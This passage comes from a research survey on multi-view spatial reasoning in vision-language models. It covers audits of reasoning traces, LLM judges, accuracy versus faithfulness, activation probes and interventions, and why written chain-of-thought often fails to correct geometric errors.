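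The larger models may write traces that support their answers better, or they may grade themselves more leniently. In both cases, a reader is less likely to notice an error from the text alone. A small model's trace often reveals the error by contradicting itself, while larger models more often reason consistently from a false premise.

Models can also give a sensible answer to each question but contradict themselves between questions. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests this with objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, each shown from two opposite sides. One question asks how many blocks there are of each colour, and another asks which colours are most common. The second answer follows from the first, but the direct answers of twelve open models matched their own counts for only 21.6 percent of the objects.

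Training on the counting task did not remove the contradiction. After 800 practice examples, Qwen3.5-27B got every colour count right for 68.6 percent of the objects, up from 3.0 percent. But it named the most common colours correctly only 35.0 percent of the time from the images, compared with 74.2 percent when given its own counts as text. For objects it had counted perfectly, the figures were 40.8 and 99.4 percent, respectively. The model can work out the most common colours from written counts, but it evidently doesn't rely on those counts when it answers from the images.

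Asking a model two questions whose answers must agree is an easy way to catch errors without knowing the scene, since conflicting answers mean at least one is wrong. But answers that agree may both still be wrong. For example, a model that misidentifies View 2 as facing south will give matching answers to several questions about the room.

### Audits of single images

Several audits check traces about one image. They cannot test alignment, but they test the kind of description with which a multi-view trace begins.

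In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) use a judging model to sort the steps of a trace into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which work with text already in the trace. The judge checks only the perception steps against the image, and the unfaithful perception rate is the share of them that are wrong. In this report's terms, that rate measures accuracy rather than faithfulness.

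ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, had these results on three sets of questions:

| Question set | Wrong perception steps | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| MMEvalPro | 13.4 | 78.7 |
| HallusionBench | 22.0 | 55.3 |

The model had the lowest rate of wrong image descriptions on the question set where its answers were least accurate. The three sets differ in difficulty and format, so their order means little, but a low rate of wrong descriptions clearly doesn't guarantee right answers. The method would find no errors in the bin trace, because the claim that View 2 faces south is inferred from the chair's change of side, and a judge would count it as a reasoning step and not check it.

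In *Trace, Verify, and Correct*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) check claims with measuring tools instead of relying on a judge's view of the image. A model first extracts four kinds of claim from the trace: that an object exists, where it is in the image, where it is relative to another object, and which of two objects is nearer. A program then uses evidence from an object detector and a depth estimator to label each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. It gives a firm verdict on whether an object exists only if the estimated probability is at least 0.875 or at most 0.125.

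Even when the image supported every claim in a trace, InternVL3.5-8B answered only 51.1 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 34.4 percent when the image contradicted at least one claim. This difference does not prove that the false claims caused the wrong answers, because a difficult image can lead to both. In a sample of 200 questions, human graders found that the images supported 82 percent of the claims they could settle, but only 45 percent of the answers were right.

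False claims also built up as the traces went on, so the opening was again the most reliable part. ReMindView-Bench has the same pattern, but its later phases also deal with harder relations. Even when describing a single image, a model makes more false claims towards the end.

*SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) uses a scene graph as the reference, which is a human-made list of the objects in a photograph and the relations between them. Its 899 test questions mostly concern left and right, often in two steps. One asks whether any kittens are visible beyond some bread, which is to the right of a plate with a knife on the left. The photograph shows birds there but no kittens. InternVL3.5-8B gave the right answer, then added irrelevant details about a waterfront and outdoor dining.

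The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores each trace from 0 to 1 on how well it is grounded in the scene graph. Sousa and colleagues call this score "faithfulness", but it measures accuracy, as the perception rate does. They define a shortcut as a right answer whose trace scores 0.5 or less. The table gives the shortcut rate for six of their nine models, the rate under a stricter definition (0.4 or less), and the rate with GPT-5.6 as the judge.

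| Model | Right answers | Shortcut rate | At 0.4 or less | GPT-5.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3 | 58.0 | 29.6 | 69.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 47.3 | 14.2 | 65.3 |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3 | 45.3 | 0.3 | 59.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9 | 39.0 | 0.9 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 26.0 | 1.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 37.3 |

The word "shortcut" is too strong for most of these cases. The judge's instructions define a score of 0.5 as reasoning that is mostly grounded but has weak or missing support in some step. When the limit drops to 0.4, the rate falls to nearly zero for four of the six models. Only the two InternVL models often gave right answers with traces that the judge scored as badly grounded.

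Many of the traces that scored 0.5 restated the question as an assertion. When asked whether there was a teddy bear to the right of some hanging bears, one model answered only that there was. The statement was not false, but it gave no reasoning to check. Long traces can also fail to support their answers. In one 13,000-word trace, Qwen3-VL-8B kept reversing its conclusion and stopped without settling the relation, yet the trace counted as a correct answer.

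### Models as judges

Most of these audits use a model to read the traces, and its accuracy can depend on the reference material it is given. In a test on MMSI-Bench, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify the main type of error in a wrong answer. It chose the right label in 53 percent of cases when given only the correct answer, and in 78 percent when also given a human solution.

With only the correct answer, a judge can tell that a trace went wrong but not where. In the bin trace, the model could have missed the correct answer, "south-east", by getting a camera direction wrong, confusing east and west, or mismatching an object. A human solution would include the step "View 2 faces east", which would locate the error. The judge also needs the human solution because it shares the weakness of the models it grades. GPT-4o answers only about 30 percent of these questions correctly, so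 it can hardly reconstruct the scene without help.

ReMindView-Bench gives its judges the true relations, which should help them at least as much as a human solution would. But Xue and colleagues don't compare their judges with human graders, so we don't know how large the judges' errors are. Averaging across three judges reduces the effect of one judge's errors but doesn't correct mistakes that all three share.

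Uppaal and colleagues graded traces for 300 questions themselves and measured how closely several judges agreed with them, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.93 for identifying which steps describe the image and 0.69 for identifying which descriptions are wrong. The older LLaVA-NeXT scored 0.54 and 0.45. Even with a single image, then, a good judge is less reliable at detecting false descriptions than at identifying which steps are descriptions.

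Sousa and colleagues had two people score each of 198 traces. The rank correlation between their grounding scores was 0.44, and between the judge's scores and a person's it was 0.49. They conclude that the judge performs as well as a human grader could. The low correlations also mean that people disagree a lot about what counts as well grounded, so a single trace's score is weak evidence. Averages over hundreds of traces are more reliable, and the two judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order. The absolute rates are much less certain, because Qwen3-VL-8B's shortcut rate was 26 percent with one judge and 59 percent with the other.

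Models are poor at finding errors in their own traces. When Uppaal and colleagues asked ThinkLite-VL to flag its own false descriptions, it scored 31 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 98. However, the labels used as the answer key came from Claude 4 Sonnet, and both Claude models agreed much less with people, so the score of 98 may partly reflect two related models making the same judgements.

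Where coordinates exist, a judge can translate the sentence "View 2 faces south" into a camera direction, and a program can check that direction against the coordinates. The judge may still misread the sentence, but it doesn't have to determine which way the camera actually faces.

### Inaccurate traces and unfaithful ones

The comparisons with coordinates, human solutions, scene graphs and images test whether a trace is accurate, but not whether it produced the answer. As Uppaal and colleagues point out, a model may derive the answer directly from its internal features without using the trace.

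A trace can be accurate without being faithful to how the model reached its answer, and the reverse is also possible. If the mistaken half turn really led the model to "west", the bin trace is inaccurate but faithful. If the model had instead guessed "south-east" and then written a flawless argument to justify it, that trace would be accurate but unfaithful. An audit against the floor plan checks only accuracy, so it would reject the first trace and accept the second.

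A right answer with a wrong trace is only weak evidence that the trace is unfaithful. In the example where two mistakes cancel out, the model may have followed every written step. An answer that contradicts its trace is better evidence, because the written steps cannot fully explain it. The self-consistency test can therefore expose some unfaithful traces, but it cannot confirm that a trace is faithful, since a justification written after the answer was chosen will usually fit it.

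Another approach is to remove the images. In *ProSR*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked a version of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 480 spatial questions, many from multi-view sets, then repeated them with blank images of the same size. At first the model gave the same answer both times in 38.5 percent of cases. After further reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right answer and format, this rose to 57.9 percent, and accuracy with blank images rose from 36.9 to 53.5 percent.

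If a model gives the same answer without the images, a trace full of visual evidence probably does not describe how the model reached that answer. The training seems to have made the model rely more on the wording of the questions. The test questions came from the same sources as the training data, so the model may have learned which answers are common there. But an unchanged answer does not prove that any particular trace is unfaithful, because the model may have read from the image the same answer it would otherwise have guessed. A changed answer shows that the images mattered, but not that the trace is faithful, because images can affect the answer without affecting it through the written steps.

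| Method | Inaccurate traces | Unfaithful traces |
|---|---|---|
| Phase scores from known coordinates (Xue and colleagues) | Yes, within and across views | No |
| Comparison with a human solution (Yang and colleagues) | Yes, within and across views | No |
| Scene graph and judge (Sousa and colleagues) | Yes, in a single image | No |
| Perception steps and judge (Uppaal and colleagues) | Only false descriptions, in a single image | No |
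| Detector and depth estimator (Yang, Chen and colleagues) | Only four kinds of claim, in a single image | No |
| Self-consistency (Xue and colleagues) | No | Only if the answer contradicts the trace |
| Blank images (Li, Wan and colleagues) | No | Only if the answer does not depend on the images |

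## What the model's activations show

In the invented trace about the bin, the model writes that View 2 faces south when it actually faces east. The trace does not show why. The model may not have represented a camera facing east at all, or it may have represented one but based its answer on something else. Both failures can produce the same text, so researchers look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

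A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, about 30 in a small model and 60 in a larger one. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Outside researchers can record hidden states only in open models, so the results below all come from open models. None of these has more than 38 billion parameters.

### Reading a quantity from hidden states

A probe is a small model trained to read one quantity from hidden states. To test for depth, a researcher renders many scenes with known depths, runs the vision-language model on them and records h, the average hidden state of the image tokens that cover an object. The researcher then chooses weights w and a constant b so that

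estimated depth = w · h + b

comes as close as possible to the true depth, and tests the result on new scenes. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A negative score is worse than guessing the average.

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) used single images of coloured blocks, balls and cones on a flat floor. A probe on layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-4B predicted depth from the model's activations with an R² of 0.93. But when the model drew the scenes from above, the ratio of depth to width in its maps was only a quarter of the true ratio, and it judged only 61.8 percent of true-or-false statements about the scenes correctly.

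The probe result suggests, but does not show, that the model encodes geometry it doesn't use. The same kind of probe scored 0.87 when Dan gave it exact pixel measurements of each object instead of hidden states, and a more flexible method scored 0.95. The hidden states may therefore contain little more than where each object is in the picture, from which a trained probe can calculate depth. Qwen3-VL-4B also did no better when it received the floor coordinates as text, scoring 53.0 percent, so it evidently has trouble using even a correct layout.

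For closed models, Dan could only compare answers to different inputs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at low reasoning effort, got 78 to 86 percent right when given the picture and 99 to 100 percent when given coordinates plus a definition of each relation. They can use a layout when they have one, so most of their errors come from getting the layout from the picture. These scores can't show whether the models have a correct layout in their activations.

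Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested whether probes detect more than simple image cues. Each probe estimated the viewing direction from one image, using the activations of one of eight vision networks, which included the image encoders CLIP and SigLIP. The scenes contained two balls whose centres stayed at the same pixels while the camera moved around them. For familiar camera positions, a small network given only measured sizes and shadows did as well as the probes. For positions outside the training range, the small network's error rose to 63 degrees, while the errors of the probes on seven of the eight networks stayed within 6 to 8 degrees. These seven networks therefore encode the viewing direction in a way that those measurements don't explain, but this doesn't show that they use it. When Ding edited the encoded direction in an image generator, the objects changed but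 the viewpoint did not.

### Changing the hidden states

An intervention is a stronger test than a probe. The researcher changes a hidden state and checks whether the answer changes too.

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models can tell which of two objects in a single image is closer to the camera. They trained a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations, using scenes where neither height in the picture nor apparent size predicted depth. Closer objects usually appear lower in a picture, so the researchers also rendered scenes where the closer object appears higher. In these scenes, the probe identified the closer object 99.0 percent of the time, while the model answered correctly 42.8 percent of the time. The probe's accuracy fell to 63 percent when a grey image replaced the real one, so it depended on the picture.

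They then strengthened the signal by adding the "closer" direction to the hidden states of the object the probe identified as closer and subtracting it from the other object's. This uses the model's own depth signal, not the true answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after this change, for scenes and photographs in which the closer object appears higher.

| Model | Rendered, before | Rendered, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
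|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8 | 71.4 | 75.0 | 80.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4 | 47.0 | 46.5 | 61.8 |
| InternVL3-38B | 24.2 | 32.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.8 | 57.0 | 52.8 | 47.2 |

Random directions left Qwen3-VL-8B at 41.5 percent on the rendered scenes. For this model, at least, the activations contained the correct depth order, but the model used it too little in its answer. The weak results for InternVL3-38B and the losses for Gemma-4-31B on photographs show that researchers cannot always use a readable signal to correct the answer.

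Even when a probe and an intervention both succeed, they may not show that the model is using the image. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object in a single image lies relative to another. On questions about above and below, a probe found the right answer 94 percent of the time, while the model gave it only 59 percent of the time. Amplifying the signal raised the model's accuracy to 79 percent. When they replaced the image with a blank grey one, the model's accuracy stayed at about 60 percent, and amplification still added 19 points.

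Those 19 points cannot have come from looking at the scene. Liao and colleagues attribute them to a habit of answering "above". A habit that is the same for every question can't fully explain the probe's results, though. The objects' names probably help too, since lamps tend to be above tables. Running the probe on blank images would help settle this.

The blank image gave different results for other directions. Accuracy on left and right fell from 82 to 49 percent, so those answers did depend on the picture. Accuracy on front and back rose from 31 to 45 percent, which suggests that the model was picking up real geometric information from the picture and using it backwards.

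### When a position reaches the answer

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, studied where in the computation a spatial code begins to affect the answer. They showed ten open models one photograph at a time and asked which quarter of the photograph, such as the top left, an object was in. This task is much easier than a multi-view question because it needs neither depth nor a second camera.

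They did not train a probe. They relied on earlier work by Kang and colleagues, who found that models encode an object's position as a roughly linear code. For each quarter q, Wang and Xu averaged the hidden states of the word that names the object, over photographs in which the object is in that quarter. Call this average C(q). To push an object towards another quarter, they added

α × (C(target) − C(source))

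to the hidden state of its name at one layer, usually with α = 5. They measured how often the answer switched to the target quarter and subtracted the rate for a random push of the same size.

When the prompt asked for only a letter, the push worked in all ten models, with a peak effect of 8 to 33 percentage points. The effect peaked between layers 12 and 32, later in the larger models. Pushes in the earliest layers did almost nothing, although the position code is already available around layers 4 to 8. Pushing in the wrong direction, or at a word that doesn't name the object, changed the result by at most about 3 points.

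Position information also seems to move through the prompt, from the object's name to the last token, from which the model produces its answer. In InternVL3-8B, on a second set of photographs, pushing the activations at the object's name worked best at layer 12 (11 points), and pushing them at the last token worked best at layer 20 (46 points).

These pushes are five times the real difference between two quarters. With α = 1, the effect was at most about 5 points in any model. The image tokens still carry the true position, so a small change to one word may be unlikely to change the answer. The experiment shows that the code can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much the code normally affects it.

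The prompt made a large difference. The table shows the push's effect, in percentage points, for six of the models at the layer where the "describe" prompt had its largest effect.

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | Describe where the object is, then give only a letter | Give only a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 | 13.6 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.6 | 11.7 | 8.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.0 | 10.3 | 15.8 |
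| InternVL3-8B | 0.0 | 16.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0 | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.0 | 40.3 | 6.9 |

Wang and Xu conclude that step-by-step prompts block this route in most models, while prompts that direct attention to the image keep it open. But the first column shows which letter the model favours immediately after the prompt, when a model given the step-by-step prompt is about to write its steps rather than an answer. The "describe" prompt also asks for only a letter, while the step-by-step prompt does not, so the difference may come partly from the requested format.

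Three models were also checked at the point where each one writes its answer letter. The push still raised the target letter's score in all three. It also switched answers in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, by 12.5 points, but switched almost none in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. So in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, writing out the steps seems to delay the effect more than block it. In Janus-Pro-7B, the push affected first-letter preferences more than in any other model, but it barely changed accuracy when the model generated full answers.

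Wang and Xu also looked for the parts of the model responsible. Each layer divides its attention among several units called heads. Earlier studies identified spatial heads by where they attend, which shows correlation but not causation, so Wang and Xu switched heads off one at a time. In InternVL3-8B, removing one head in layer 27 increased the effect of the push under the step-by-step prompt by 6.3 points, far more than removing any of the other 31 heads in that layer. A similar search in LLaVA-OneVision-7B found no such head. The InternVL3-8B result needs repeating, because the effect before removal was 9.5 points in this experiment but exactly zero in the main results for the same model and prompt.

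### Hidden states for several views

None of these experiments required a model to combine views. Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B 16 frames from a camera moving around each rendered scene. They averaged each object's hidden states over the frames and trained probes to predict the object's coordinates from the averages. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, R² was −0.09 for a horizontal coordinate, worse than guessing the average coordinate. It was 0.28 for height, but all the objects stood on the floor, so the height of an object's centre depended only on its size.

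The hidden states still contained some information about the layout. Wang and Gao estimated and removed the part of the hidden state that stays the same wherever an object of a given colour and shape is placed. In the middle layers, what remained resembled the layout of the scene, in that nearby objects had more similar hidden states than expected by chance. A probe can therefore fail because other information obscures the geometry. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, colour accounted for 11.9 percent of the size of the hidden states, and position for less than 0.1 percent.

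Wang and Gao write that this spatial code controls the model's outputs, but their intervention does not test that. They pushed hidden states along the direction that the probe reads, then measured the probe's estimate instead of the model's answers. In a more informative experiment, they swapped the objects' positions and asked again whether one object was left of, right of, in front of or behind another. Only 7.3 percent of the answers changed, although the swap should reverse about half of the correct ones, so the model was hardly using the layout on these questions.

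Wang and Gao's result for colour is harder to interpret because the questions identify objects by colour. Swapping the objects' colours changed 41.0 percent of the answers about which object is nearer to a third, which they take as evidence that the model relies on colour instead of position. But after a swap, the same words may refer to a different object, or to none.

Vision-language models can also fail to benefit from geometric information because of its form. *Parsing Visual Latents for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* reports that features from separate vision networks capture scene geometry and matches between views, but that giving these features to vision-language models as greyscale images did not help.

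Xue and colleagues recorded the model's scores for every possible next token at the end of each phase of the multi-view reasoning traces from ReMindView-Bench. They then trained a probe to predict the final answer from these scores. The probe's loss, which measures how badly it predicts, rose from phase to phase and was higher for larger models. They interpret this as the models progressively losing task-relevant information.

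The experiment cannot show whether the geometry was present in the activations. The probe is described as linear, but it is a four-layer network, so it may do some of the computation itself. More importantly, it predicts the model's own answer, not the true layout, so it could be perfectly accurate even if the model always reached the same wrong direction early. The loss may also rise simply because next-token scores mostly reflect what the model is about to write, which at the end of a phase may just be the next heading.

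### Entropy as a warning

Xue and colleagues also measured entropy, which is how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose a model is about to write which way View 2 faces, and only "south" and "east" are possible. If each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If "south" has a probability of 0.9 and "east" 0.1, the entropy is about 0.47 bits.

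In all three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, traces with wrong answers had higher entropy on average than traces with right answers, and the difference was clearest in the larger models. Entropy might therefore help detect some errors that the self-consistency check misses, especially in larger models.

Entropy can show that a model is uncertain, but it can't identify a confident error. If the correct answer is "east", a model that gives "south" a probability of 0.9 can have the same entropy as one that gives "east" 0.9. Entropy also rises when a model splits probability between "sofa" and "couch", which has nothing to do with geometry. A practical warning would need a threshold, along with figures for how many wrong traces it catches and how many right ones it flags by mistake, and a difference in averages doesn't provide these.

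## Why longer written reasoning often leaves the error in place

A model that wrongly concludes that View 2 faces south may not correct the error by reasoning for longer before it answers. In multi-view tasks, written reasoning steps raise some models' scores, lower others' and often change very little, although they have greatly improved results in mathematics and logic.

To measure the effect of longer reasoning, some researchers use chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to write out its steps before answering, and compare its score with the same model's score when it answers directly. Others compare a model trained to reason before answering with a version that lacks this training, but the two then differ in more than the length of their reasoning. The cleanest method is to keep the model fixed and change only how much it may reason, but researchers have seldom done this with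 multi-view questions.

### Asking for written steps

An early finding came from *Thinking in Space* (2024), a study of first-person video by Jihan Yang, Shusheng Yang and colleagues. According to Yeh and colleagues, it found that chain-of-thought methods had limited advantages for models already strong at spatial reasoning, such as Gemini 1.5.

Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, testing 21 models on 13 sets of spatial questions. They told the models only to solve each question, then repeated the test with an added instruction to write out the thinking first. They report that this added instruction, known as chain-of-thought prompting, lowered accuracy by an average of 3 percent. The eight open models in their main chart lost between 0.6 and 4.5 points, about 2.3 on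 average.

Most of the 13 sets are about single images, so this average is weak evidence about combining views. The two multi-view sets are MindCube and MMSI-Bench:

| Model | MindCube, direct | MindCube, with steps | MMSI-Bench, direct | MMSI-Bench, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.7 | 40.4 | 25.8 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.1 | 30.8 | 26.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 42.5 | 39.9 | 32.9 | 29.5 |
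| InternVL3-8B | 36.6 | 41.6 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 47.1 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 40.3 | 40.1 | 29.5 | 26.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 48.6 | 37.5 | 30.2 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 35.1 | 35.1 | 30.4 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 43.5 | 34.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9 | 50.3 | 30.4 | 30.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 51.1 | 34.5 | 33.4 |

On each benchmark, six of the eight open models scored lower when they wrote out their reasoning, though the six were not the same. Many of the differences are too small to mean much. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 4.3 points on MindCube and gained 0.6 on MMSI-Bench, where both of its scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The largest drop, InternVL3.5-38B's fall to 12.7 percent on MMSI-Bench, probably has little to do with geometry. That score is about half what guessing would give, so many of the model's long answers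 may not have ended in a usable choice.

The same study offers what looks like good evidence for long reasoning. It includes eight thinking models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Averaged over all 13 sets, seven of the eight scored below the original model answering directly, but on MindCube six of them beat it. However, Kancheti and colleagues also ran the test with every image replaced by a plain grey one:

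| Model | MindCube, real images | MindCube, grey images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | 35.1 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with steps | 30.8 | 28.0 |
| TreeVGR | 44.3 | 42.5 |
| GThinker | 40.2 | 41.0 |
| ViGoRL | 39.4 | 39.9 |
| Vision-G1 | 38.1 | 42.6 |
| VL-Rethinker | 37.8 | 34.4 |
| Vision-R1 | 37.0 | 35.2 |

The real images never added more than 3.4 points, and three of the thinking models did better without them. Most of these models' lead over Qwen2.5-VL-7B therefore comes from the wording of the questions and options, not from a better spatial model. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 4.3 points with the images and 4.1 without them, so this harm also comes from the wording, and a worse reading of the views is unlikely to be the cause.

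On MMSI-Bench, four of the eight thinking models came out slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by 1.1 points at most.

The prompt hardly changed the scores of OpenAI's models. GPT-5 averaged 69.65 percent when asked directly and 69.00 percent when asked for steps, and the other four models' scores changed by 0.1 to 1.2 points. But GPT-5 can reason in text that users don't see, so it may have reasoned under both prompts. It scored 26 to 31 percent on MMSI-Bench in this study, compared with 41.9 percent in the original tests by Yang and colleagues, so details of the set-up evidently affected its score more than the prompt did.

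### Thinking variants and special prompts

Suhas and colleagues compared thinking and ordinary variants of Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and MiniCPM-V-4.5 on the counting questions in OneScene-Bench. Only the questions with complementary views require a model to match objects between views. The Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL variants are separately trained models, while MiniCPM-V-4.5 is one model with a thinking mode that users can turn on.

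| Questions | Qwen3-VL-32B, ordinary | Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | Kimi-VL, ordinary | Kimi-VL, thinking | MiniCPM-V-4.5, ordinary | MiniCPM-V-4.5, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | 70.0 | 59.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| Subset overlap | 70.7 | 57.0 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 51.7 | 44.3 |
| Complementary views | 34.0 | 26.5 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 20.5 | 9.5 |

Thinking lowered eight of the nine scores. On the 200 complementary questions, Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers fell from 68 to 53, which could be due to chance, and MiniCPM-V-4.5's fell from 41 to 19, which is much less likely to be. Qwen3-VL-32B lost even more on the other two groups, where taking the larger of two counts is enough. Its long traces therefore seem to harm counting in general rather than matching specifically.

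Yang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions in MMSI-Bench for four models. GPT-4o improved modestly, and the other three got worse. When Kancheti and colleagues later tested GPT-4o on the same benchmark, step-by-step reasoning did not help, so the improvement may depend on the exact prompt.

They also gave the models a visual hint by using a matching program to find corresponding points in two images, joining the images into one picture, and drawing lines between those points. With the lines, two models did slightly better than on the same joined picture without them, and two did worse. If the models' only problem were finding matches, the lines should have helped more. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models may also need help working out the layout from the matches. But the lines clutter the picture, and the test doesn't show whether the models understood them.

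The clearest gains came from a prompt that breaks the task into the right steps. Yeh and colleagues chose 55 scenes from All-Angles Bench in which one camera could see everybody, then cropped the footage so that the people were spread over several views. They tried three prompts on the question of how many people were present:

- a general instruction to reason step by step
- self-consistency, which samples several such traces and takes the most common answer
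- "identification", which tells the model to describe each person's appearance, clothing and surroundings, compare the descriptions across views, and only then give a total

The general instruction and self-consistency each raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 15 percent of its original value. The identification prompt helped considerably more when the people were spread across the views. InternVL2.5-38B, which already counted well, gained little and in some cases got worse.

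Describing people is a good way to match them because their clothes differ and are easy to put into words. The same prompt would be much less useful for a row of identical office chairs. The identification prompt made GPT-4o perform the matching step that it had sometimes skipped when it reported the largest number of people in one view, so even this model's result doesn't show that more text is better.

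### What a trace can add

A trace cannot contain new facts about the scene. Let S be the scene, V the images as the model has encoded them, and T the trace. Mutual information, written I(S; V), measures in bits how much V reduces uncertainty about S. The model writes T using V, its training and perhaps some random sampling. Its training is equally available for a direct answer, and the random choices are unrelated to the room. So, for a given model and question,

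I(S; V, T) = I(S; V)

T contains no information about the scene beyond what V contains. This follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

In the example room, no amount of reasoning about View 1 alone will reveal the bin, because the bin is outside the picture. A second photograph shows it. Moving the camera also helped the models that Shi and colleagues tested, because each new position gave them new information.

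But the equation describes a perfect reader, and models fall far short of that. Together, the two views determine that the bin is 4 metres south of the lamp, although neither view shows both objects. To answer directly, a model must match objects across the views, account for the second camera's rotation and combine the positions, all in one pass through its layers. With a written trace, it can write down "View 2 faces east" and use that as input for the next step. Written reasoning can help when the model's activations contain the geometry but its direct answer doesn't use it.

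Visual features can contain information that the model does not use. In the coloured-block test from *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, a probe on the visual features entering Qwen3.5-27B's language model recovered the exact number of blocks of every colour for 65.0 percent of the objects, compared with 3.0 percent for the model itself. The comparison favours the probe because it had 800 training examples and the model had none, but the probe could not have learned to read counts that the features did not contain.

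Thinking did not make the geometric information in the models' visual features usable. Across twelve open models, it raised the share of objects for which models got every count right from 0.7 to 1.0 percent. A model has to extract the geometry from its visual features before it can write anything useful about it, and a longer trace does not by itself improve that extraction.

### Later steps inherit the first mistake

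Suppose a reasoning trace includes the wrong conclusion that View 2 faces south. Later steps can still place the bin relative to the box, calculate that they are about 5.7 metres apart, and confirm this distance from their depths and offsets. These steps agree because turning a whole view leaves every distance and angle within it unchanged, so more steps that use only View 2 would not reveal the error.

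The mistake shows up only if the trace includes the direction from the box to the chair as calculated from each view. In View 1 the chair is 3 metres further away than the box and 3 metres further right, so it lies to the north-east of the box. In View 2 it is 3 metres further away and 3 metres further left. If the camera faced south, further away would mean south and left would mean east, which would put the chair to the south-east. The chair can't be both north-east and south-east, so the assumed camera direction must be wrong.

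A longer trace is useful if it includes such a comparison, but models often repeat or elaborate instead. According to *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, mistakes in reading the picture often persist through the reasoning. Instructions to double-check do not reliably help. VL-Rethinker is usually prompted to question and correct itself regularly, using phrases such as "Wait, does it seem right?". In tests by Kancheti and colleagues, it averaged 61.0 percent with this prompt and 62.2 percent without it.

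Models may not correct a mistake even when given clear evidence of it. After a collision in SpaceAct, the model receives a picture that highlights the colliding part and the obstacle. Shi and colleagues report that 44 to 71 percent of collisions were still followed by another on the next turn. The models could detect that the position was wrong but had trouble working out by how much.

Inherited mistakes explain why an error survives a long trace. They don't explain why long traces would score lower than direct answers, which can start from the same wrong match. Writing out the reasoning must also introduce new failures. Each extra claim is another chance to misread an image, and some long traces end without a usable answer.

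### What words leave out

Words such as "left" and "further" cover a wide range of positions. Suppose a trace compares the chair with the box in each view of the example room and uses this to work out how far the second camera has turned from the first. How much it can conclude depends on what it writes down:

| What the trace records in both views | Possible clockwise turn of the camera |
|---|---|
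| Right of the box in View 1, left of it in View 2 | Anything except no turn |
| The same, and further away than the box in both views | More than 0 and less than 180 degrees |
| 3 metres to the side and 3 metres further away in both views | Exactly 90 degrees |

A trace that records only left and right leaves out nearly all the information about the turn. Also recording that the chair is further away than the box would have ruled out "View 2 faces south", because after a half turn the chair would be nearer. It would not distinguish a turn of 45 degrees from one of 135.

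Some results in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* fit this explanation. Its benchmark, BedBench, has thirteen tasks about blocks and simple shapes. With up to 1,024 tokens of thinking, the open models gained 13.8 points on judging whether an object fits into a container and 13.9 points on counting its different colours. Both tasks break into steps that are easy to write down, such as comparing two dimensions or listing colours. Accuracy fell on estimating the total number of blocks, and larger thinking budgets lowered it on that task and on matching an object to its flat projections.

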